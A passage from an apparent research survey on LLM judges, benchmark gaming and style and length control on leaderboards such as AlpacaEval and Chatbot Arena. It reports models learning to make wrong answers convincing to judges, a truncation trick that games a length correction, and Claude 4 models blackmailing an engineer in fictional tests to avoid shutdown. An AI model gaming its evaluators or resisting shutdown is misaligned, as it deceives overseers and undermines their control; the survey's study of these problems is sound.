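A model can also learn to make wrong answers look right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on the ones it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used an answer key to choose the training pairs instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated.

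Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so higher accuracy limits it. When the model was allowed to reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only about 9 points. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so a preference for length can't explain the result.

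Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found the same pattern with separate judges. Across 12 pairings of a judge and a model, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average, but the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family was harder to fool, with acceptance rising from 47% to 58% and accuracy ending where it started. Even that judge accepted a solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

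Training with the answer key raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points, so its lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller model made no detectable progress with the key either, possibly because the training was too short.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Human votes can be a training target too. When Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", and this was not the version that people could download.

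Within days, LMArena said in a statement posted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also updated its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the customised version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd after LMArena added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

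In Meta's defence, heise online notes in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that the site did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry as optimised for conversation.

This suggests that a company can gain many places on a preference leaderboard by tuning a model for it, but the voters were people, so it isn't evidence about LLM judges. It's also unclear from these statements what Meta changed, and the two versions may have differed in substance as well as style, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from style.

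### Removing the bias from the reward

Several methods try to correct the reward before it shapes the model. Most of them target length, which is easy to measure.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). The two together have to predict the preference labels. An extra term in the training objective pushes the length output to follow the answer's length $L$ and the quality output to ignore it:

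$$|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality output. Its correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy at predicting human preferences was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

The method treats any link between reward and length as spurious, so it may also penalise answers that are longer because they are more complete. It also did not remove all of the bias. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the quality output agreed with them only 45% of the time, up from 39% for the ordinary model. Based on the published accuracies, it still chose the longer answer in roughly 73% of pairs, while people did so in about 65%. This is possible because the correlation covers answers to many different questions, while a preference compares two answers to the same one.

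In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) changed the training data instead. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers in two ways, either changing the length but keeping the meaning, or making the content worse but keeping the length. They treated a reward model's original preference as biased if changing only the length reversed it in more than half of the comparisons, which happened for 47% of about 50,000 pairs. They then retrained the reward model on the rewritten answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a similar method on a wider set of biases.

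This approach assumes that a rewrite can change length without changing content, and that a preference between answers of the same length reflects content. The second assumption is doubtful, since such answers can still differ in tone and formatting.

On Chatbot Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, the reward model's accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is about chance. Its average on RewardBench, a test of reward models, was also close to chance at 51%. Even so, a model trained with it wrote answers about half as long as those from a model trained with the original reward model, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 37%, compared with 19%. The model probably learned little besides brevity from such a weak reward model.

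Post-hoc reward calibration needs no retraining of the reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus from the average reward of answers with similar lengths, $\hat r(L)$, and correct the gap between two answers:

$$\text{corrected gap} = r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \left[\hat r(L_1) - \hat r(L_2)\right]$$

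If 300-word answers score 2 points higher on average than 100-word ones, for example, a correction for length counts a 300-word answer as better only when it beats a 100-word one by more than 2 points. Across 33 reward models, this correction raised RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average, with individual changes from about −1 to +9. It helped most where the length bias was strongest. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

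The estimate needs many answers at every length and a bonus that changes gradually with length. More importantly, it assumes that longer answers are no better on average. If they are better, the method subtracts real quality along with the bias.

All of these methods require someone to identify the bias first and find a way to measure it. Huang and colleagues also applied theirs to markdown, but it would be harder to measure how confident or flattering an answer sounds. In the earlier example, removing the weight on length still leaves the model free to improve whichever feature is next easiest to change.

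### Training on cases like the test

A similar problem arises when developers train a model on situations that resemble a safety test. Anthropic found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to fix this, mostly tested on Claude Sonnet 4.

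They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and used an LLM judge to keep only transcripts in which the model had behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts with the company's reward model was even less effective, probably because it was a poor judge of behaviour in such situations. Training on answers that explained the model's ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

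But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

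Training worked better on very different material, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Only 3 million tokens of this material matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on an automated alignment assessment. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time on the original test.

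## Can length and style be removed from the score statistically?

The operator of a benchmark can adjust models' scores for length and style after the judging, usually with regression. The operator uses thousands of past verdicts to estimate how much an answer gains from being longer or more heavily formatted, then calculates how each model would have scored without that gain.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

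Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's AlpacaEval win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They used logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the total into a probability. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the model's answer is

$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

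where $\text{logistic}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the model term, which measures the general difference in strength between the two models. In the middle term, the length term, $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how much the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ reflects how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, which may, for example, be much better at coding than at other tasks.

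The regression divides the length difference by its standard deviation, a measure of how much such differences typically vary. The tanh function then squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76, two gives 0.96 and three gives 0.995, so once an answer is much longer, further length hardly changes the value. The formula is also symmetric, so swapping two models turns a 60% win rate into 40%, and a baseline compared with itself always scores 50%.

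Suppose a model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1, the model term is −0.4 and the instruction term is zero. The total is $-0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36$, which gives a raw win rate of 59%. Setting the length difference to zero removes the effect of length. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, only the −0.4 remains, and the win rate falls to 40%. The judge preferred the model's answer, but according to the regression it would have preferred the baseline's if both had been equally long. The published score averages this corrected win rate over all 805 instructions.

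Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models together, and then fitted the other terms separately for each model. Adding a model therefore doesn't change the scores of earlier ones. The correction also needs no new verdicts from the judge.

### What the correction achieved

To test it, Dubois and colleagues told six models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table shows four models' win rates with each instruction and with the standard prompt.

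| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Raw | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
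| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Corrected | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For Claude 2.1, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2. The correction also raised both models' scores, and relative to those scores, both gaps shrank. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

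The correction also reordered the leaderboard substantially. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of the open model Mistral that the company Snorkel had tuned on preferences wrote answers more than twice as long as GPT-4's, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Open models trained on preferences generally lost the most places, which fits the suspicion that some had benefited from the judge's length bias.

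After the correction, the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for this improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, so the evidence that the corrected ranking is closer to people's is good but not conclusive.

### Can a developer exploit the correction?

A developer could try to exploit the regression instead of the judge. They would keep the answers that beat the baseline and are about as long as the baseline's, and cut the rest to a few characters. The cut answers lose, and the regression attributes those losses to their length. It then predicts that the model would have a high win rate if all its answers were as long as the baseline's.

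Dubois and colleagues did this with answers from GPT-4. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. To guard against the trick, they added a penalty for large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which makes the regression attribute poor results first to the model's weakness and only the remainder to length. The penalty lowered the corrected rate to 12.2% and had almost no effect on the scores of ordinary models.

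That is still more than three times the raw rate, so the guard is only partial. But cheating wouldn't have helped here, because the ordinary GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard had corrected win rates of 30% to 38%. A simpler correction, which averaged the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter ones, was far easier to exploit. Cutting answers short raised that score by 40.8 points.

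### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The same idea works for human votes. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control for Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS then ran. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. With $s_A$ and $s_B$ as the strengths of the two models, the formula becomes

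$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\left(s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\right)$$

where $\gamma_f$ is the coefficient of feature $f$ and $z_f$ is a standardised version of

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it proportional. A 20-token difference is small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens ($20/1020$, or 0.02) but large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens ($20/60$, or 0.33).

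Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time.

The rank changes make formatting look more important than it is. Several models could share a rank because LMSYS did not separate models whose scores were too close to tell apart.

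| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling only for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini further than controlling only for length did. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, so the regression can attribute much of the same advantage to either length or formatting. The coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when length was left out, so a small coefficient doesn't show that voters ignored a feature.

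### Emoji and tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
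| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

With these controls, Grok 3 and the customised Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose. The number of emoji made almost no difference once the regression accounted for tone, so Maverick's emoji probably did little by themselves to raise its ranking.

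In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That figure also reflects differences in length and model quality, so it overstates the effect of tone. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because, as Arena (LMArena's current name) suggests, some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

LMArena's own examples show how hard it is to separate tone from substance. Its example of a very negative tone is a correct answer that calls the user's question nonsense and states that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Its example of a mildly negative tone is a lecturing answer to a riddle, which wrongly concludes that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. If other curt answers also tend to contain mistakes, the coefficient for negative tone partly measures a penalty for being wrong, and controlling for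 tone would remove that penalty from the score.

### How leaderboards use style control in 2026

Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The company released the code as an open-source package in December 2025 (LMArena, *Arena-Rank*).

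The default varies between leaderboards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in normal chat. In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. Correcting for position is much easier to justify than correcting for length, because an answer's position has no bearing on its quality.

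LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* has the same kind of control for LLM judges. LMArena announced style control in the benchmark's documentation in 2024, and the second version can fit a relative-length term together with the models' strengths. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports scores with and without length control for a new training method. On hard prompts, the model scored 20.40 without the control and 17.30 with it. Its length-controlled score was less than a point ahead of two of the three alternatives.

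Other leaderboards control for different features. *MedArena* (2026), which collects votes from clinicians, adds a term for whether an answer contains citations. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) adds loading time, because users preferred slower answers. Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought. But a model that reasons for longer may also give better answers, in which case the correction removes some of that improvement from its score.

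### Confounder or mediator?

LMSYS calls length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues treat it as a mediator. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the effect. For example, if one model received easier questions, question difficulty would be a confounder, because it would be linked to which model answered and also affect the votes. A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. If a model writes long answers and people vote for them because they are long, length is a mediator.

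On a leaderboard that picks models at random, an answer's length can't influence which model is picked, because the answer hasn't been written yet. Length is therefore a mediator, meaning one of the ways the choice of model affects the score. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation, but the distinction affects what the corrected score means. Removing a confounder would give a better estimate of how well a model did, but removing length leaves out part of what the model did and estimates how it would do if it wrote differently.

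In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base model. They gave the agents people's votes to help them improve their models, and compared the results with NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model. In the second round, voters preferred NVIDIA's model to the one trained by GPT-6 Astra in 39 of 65 comparisons, and preferred Astra's in 18. With style control, the two were nearly level, at 1,061 and 1,054 points. The raw votes are a better guide for somebody choosing between these two models as they are, while the corrected scores are more useful to a developer who could change the style.

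### What if longer answers are better?

A mediator's effect is also hard to estimate because something else may influence both the mediator and the outcome. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer to a difficult question both longer and more accurate.

Let $\Delta q$ be the difference in quality between two answers and $\Delta L$ the difference in length. Suppose that the judge's verdict depends on

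$$\Delta q + \beta \Delta L$$

where $\beta$ is the judge's length bias. Now suppose that longer answers also tend to be better, so that $\Delta q = a + b\,\Delta L$. The verdict then depends on

$$a + (b + \beta)\Delta L$$

The regression uses only lengths and verdicts, so it can estimate the sum $b+\beta$ but can't separate the judge's length bias, $b$, from the extra quality that comes with length, $\beta$. Setting the length difference $\Delta L$ to zero therefore removes both.

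For example, let $a$ be zero and measure length in units of 100 words. If the judge has no length bias but 100 extra words add useful facts worth 1 point of quality, the longer answer wins 73% of the time. If the extra words are padding and the judge has a length bias of 1, the longer answer also wins 73% of the time. The correction gives 50% in both cases, which is right for padding but removes a real advantage when the extra words add useful facts.

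Including a term for each model's strength in the regression helps a little. If better models tend to write longer answers, the regression can attribute their advantage to the model rather than to length. But when a model's more detailed answers are also its better ones, the regression can still attribute their quality to length.

Some evidence suggests that length and quality go together. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges' scores rose with length, but the relationship effectively disappeared once the regression controlled for human scores of the same answers. Either the longer answers were better or people shared the judges' bias toward length. Hu and colleagues found on AlpacaEval that people also preferred comprehensive answers.

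A randomised experiment can be more reliable than statistical adjustment, though it answers a slightly different question. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) first adjusted for length statistically and found that this over-corrected. It then instructed the models to write answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, and compared answers by requested length instead of actual length. This matters because a model may exceed the target mainly on questions where it has more to say. A benchmark could likewise compare models at equal lengths, although a length limit also changes what an answer contains.

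### Features that the formula leaves out

Style control removes only the effects of features that someone has measured. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested a longer list of features on about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. Besides formatting and length, they measured readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety, defined as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window.

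Vocabulary variety had one of the clearest effects. An answer one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length. Arena's 2024 formula has no term for vocabulary variety, and it isn't obvious that it should have one, since an answer that makes more distinct points will also use more varied words.

The ranking depended heavily on which features the regression controlled for. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places when the regression controlled only for formatting, and 48 places on nearly the same votes when it also controlled for length and language. With all the features included, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. Yet the regression's accuracy in predicting the winner of each comparison rose only from 63.5% with formatting alone to 64.2% with all the features. The votes therefore provide little help in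 choosing between corrections that produce very different rankings.

Coefficients also vary between groups of voters and models. In *RSI Arena*, the coefficient for lists was 0.294 in the first round, nearly ten times the 0.031 that LMSYS had found. The two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, so the estimates are imprecise, but the difference is still a reason not to apply one leaderboard's coefficients to another. An LLM judge's preferences may differ from those of either group of voters, so an operator should estimate the coefficients from that judge's own verdicts.

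Statistical control may not fully remove the effect of even a feature included in the formula, such as length. In *RSI Arena*, one model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 between rounds, and its style-controlled rating improved by 172 points relative to NVIDIA's model. Answers of 61 tokens are often too short to be helpful, so much of this improvement may be real. But the formula assumes a particular relationship between length and votes, and if that assumption is wrong for such a large change, part of the advantage of length stays in the score.

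### What would show that a correction works?

Dubois and colleagues judged their correction partly by how well the new ranking matched Chatbot Arena's. They call human votes a "silver standard" because voters may also focus on surface features. A few months later, LMSYS reported a coefficient of 0.249 for length, which supported that concern.

Voters also reward length, and a shared bias raises agreement, so the rise in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 is harder to interpret. The correction probably raised the correlation because the leaderboard had rewarded length even more than voters did. Once the leaderboard's bias matched the voters', removing more of it would lower the correlation.

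Zilinskas and colleagues compared their raw and adjusted rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measured capability better. They recommend publishing both to show how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

In July 2026, Arena added a more direct check, an optional ranking that combines human votes with factual accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog*. AI agents with web search estimate how likely each checkable claim in an answer is to be true, and the answer with the higher average wins a separate comparison on accuracy. By default, these comparisons carry 25% of the weight in the combined ranking and human votes carry 75%.

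Arena argues that rewarding style is acceptable in itself, since a chatbot has to communicate well, but worries more that style hides errors. Across models, scores for factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with scores from human votes. Most OpenAI models rose as accuracy counted for more, while Anthropic's models generally fell or stayed level. Unlike style control, weighting accuracy doesn't penalise a long answer whose claims are all correct. It again depends on AI systems, this time to check facts, though Arena calibrates their estimates against a set of verified claims.

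## Do stronger judges and detailed rubrics solve the problem?

Statistical control adjusts the scores after the judge has given them. The alternative is to improve the judge, by using a stronger model or giving it better instructions. The best judges of 2026 are far better than those of 2024 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on most subjects a misleading style now hardly affects them. There is much less evidence of progress on questions without a checkable answer, and detailed rubrics have their own problems.

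### Tests with a known right answer

The benchmarks LLMBar, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 test judges on answers whose quality is already known. Most of the recent results here come from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which compared 17 judges, including JEV, a cheap commercial judge that outputs only a verdict and its probabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt for comparing answers included instructions to put correctness first and not to prefer an answer "merely for length or confident style".

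Each pair of answers in LLMBar has one that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. In some of the adversarial pairs, the wrong answer responds to a similar but different instruction, so it can look good to a judge that doesn't read the question closely. The best of five models from 2024 scored 33 percentage points higher than the weakest on the adversarial pairs. In 2026, GPT-6 chose the correct answer in 89.9% of 355 LLMBar pairs, and JEV did so in 82.3%.

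RM-Bench varies the style of the answers. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three versions: concise, detailed plain text and detailed markdown. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs. A pair is hard when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and easy when the right answer is more elaborate. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat guessing on hard pairs. In a 2026 test on a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-6 scored 91.8% on normal pairs and 90.1% on hard ones, so misleading style lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points. JEV fell from 85.4% to 76.6%, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 87.3% to 70.6%.

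*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove differences in style. The researchers had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept those it got right only some of the time. Each of the 350 pairs has a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the judge has to find the mistake. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which the paper compares to random guessing. That comparison is a little harsh, because the verdict had to hold up when the two answers were swapped, and a judge that guessed afresh each time would score about 25%.

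GPT-6 and the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol both reached 93.1% on these pairs. Li, Miao and colleagues counted only one order of each pair, which makes the test easier, but judges may have little room left to improve on it. Members of the research team, who couldn't see the benchmark's labels or the judges' verdicts, reviewed GPT-6's 24 apparent mistakes. They confirmed only five, sided with GPT-6 on two, and couldn't pick a winner in the other 17.

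*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because the judge usually has to find one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. Its 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. How the wrong answers were made depends on the subject. For factual accuracy, for example, some came from a model told to make subtle errors, and two LLMs had to agree on which answers were accurate.

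The best reward model in the original results averaged 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%. The hardest category was precise instructions, where Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. In 2026, GPT-6 scored 75% on a sample of 100 prompts that excluded questions with several good answers, and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 79%. These scores are unofficial, and GPT-6's 95% interval runs from 66% to 83%, but there is no sign of the large improvement seen on JudgeBench. Skywork's model was also the worst of the three main judges on RM-Bench's hard pairs, so a judge that is good at picking the right answer can still be swayed by style.

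### Style still matters in chat

GPT-6's loss on RM-Bench is small overall but larger in one subject. The table shows its accuracy by subject when it received each pair in one order.

| Subject | Wrong answer more elaborate | Same style | Right answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 77.4% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Code | 89.4% | 90.0% | 87.9% |
| Maths | 96.6% | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 97.2% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
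| Requests to answer | 90.0% | 88.1% | 88.6% |

Misleading style made almost no difference to GPT-6 on code, maths or safety, but it lowered its chat score by about 9 points. The chat result comes from only 106 prompts, so the true loss could be quite a bit smaller or larger. Style probably matters more on chat because GPT-6 can check a maths answer regardless of its style, but often has no such test for a chat answer. This matters for judged benchmarks because they mostly exist to score open-ended answers.

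### Can training remove the bias?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for 12 biases in four groups:

- surface qualities of the answer: length, citations, attractive formatting, confidence, flattery, emotional tone and concrete detail;
- misleading context, such as a claim that most people prefer one of the answers;
- the position of the answers;
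- statements about the writer's gender or race.

They started from pairs of answers that people had labelled. For each surface quality, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the quality to the worse one and removing it from the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the better answer was still better. The main measure is the flip rate, as in the tests of safety judges.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had a flip rate of 35.2%, compared with 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.3% for o4-mini. Zhou, Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes judges more robust, but Kimi-K2-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning before it answers, had a similar rate, 12.4%. Some biases still strongly affected the better judges. Added length flipped 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, and attractive formatting flipped 22.1% of Claude's. None of the judges was newer than 2025.

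The flip rates of the better judges also include a lot of noise. Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues then trained judges to resist these biases. They used GPT-4o to write extra wrong answers that contained subtle errors and displayed one of the features. They trained a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B first on a small set of worked examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded choosing the right answer.

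| Training | Flip rate | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| Same method, no bias examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% | 61.8% |
| With bias examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% | 59.3% |

The training worked well on the biases it targeted and slightly reduced the judge's general accuracy. But the judge became more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals, which suggests that it had learned to penalise the features themselves. In both the new training examples and the test of surface qualities, the confident or well-formatted answer was always the wrong one, so a judge that simply penalised confidence would do well on both. Ruling this out would require pairs in which the better answer has the feature. RM-Bench includes such pairs, and the judge did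 slightly worse there than the one trained without bias examples, but a reward model trained with similar data did slightly better.

### Questions without an answer key

Judges do much worse when there is nothing to check an answer against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices with experts' labels on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

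The test is so small that a judge that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Even the best result is therefore at the edge of what luck could produce, and a score somewhat below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers bad proposals. The human estimate also shows that people often disagree about such proposals. Still, these results don't support the idea that judges that excel at maths and code are also good judges of research.

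Li, Miao and colleagues found a similar weakness in judging facts. They asked three judges whether 200 general answers contained made-up claims, without giving them any source to check. Half of the answers did, according to human labels from 2023, but the judges agreed with the labels only 53.5% to 56.0% of the time. GPT-5.4, the best of the three, still gave its verdicts an average 96% probability of being correct, so a judge's confidence was no safeguard against error. Some of the labels may be wrong, since another part of the same dataset contained many errors. The researchers also didn't run GPT-6 on this test.

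### Reasoning before the verdict

The cleanest evidence that reasoning helps comes from testing one model at different levels of reasoning effort. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. Its score rose from 69% to 90% on logic questions, where more reasoning can help a judge work out the answer, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge questions, where reasoning can't supply a fact the judge never learned.

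The gap between JEV and GPT-6 follows a similar pattern, although the two differ in much more than reasoning. They judged chat answers and refusals about equally well, where the verdict is apparent from the text. JEV was 13 points behind on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles. GPT-6 cost about $12 per 1,000 verdicts, compared with 4 cents for JEV, so an operator using GPT-6 may be paying for reasoning on many questions that don't need it.

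In Soumik's trials, step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown in two judges but did not remove it.

### Reference answers

A correct reference answer helps a judge, as Zheng and colleagues' maths test showed. Li, Miao and colleagues had judges decide whether the final choice in each of 150 multiple-choice replies matched a trusted answer. GPT-6 agreed with the existing labels 96.7% of the time, JEV 94.0%, and even the older GPT-4.1 mini 84.0%.

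Having the judge write the reference itself, as Arena-Hard-Auto does, is less useful. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, about 6 points more than with the simple prompt. The Arena-Hard prompt also instructs the judge to analyze both answers, so the reference may not account for the whole gain.

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the questions themselves. GPT-4o got 54.6% right, close to its score as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% as a solver and 64.3% as a judge. If a judge writes its own reference answer for a question it can't solve, it will often compare both answers with a wrong one. But being able to solve the problems wasn't enough on coding, where Claude solved 88% but picked the right answer in only 64% of the pairs.

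The main limit for alignment benchmarks is that many questions have no single right answer. A reference answer can establish the facts about a medicine, but not how gently a chatbot should correct a worried user. If a judge treats one good reply as the standard, it may mark down other good replies for differing from it.

### Panels of judges

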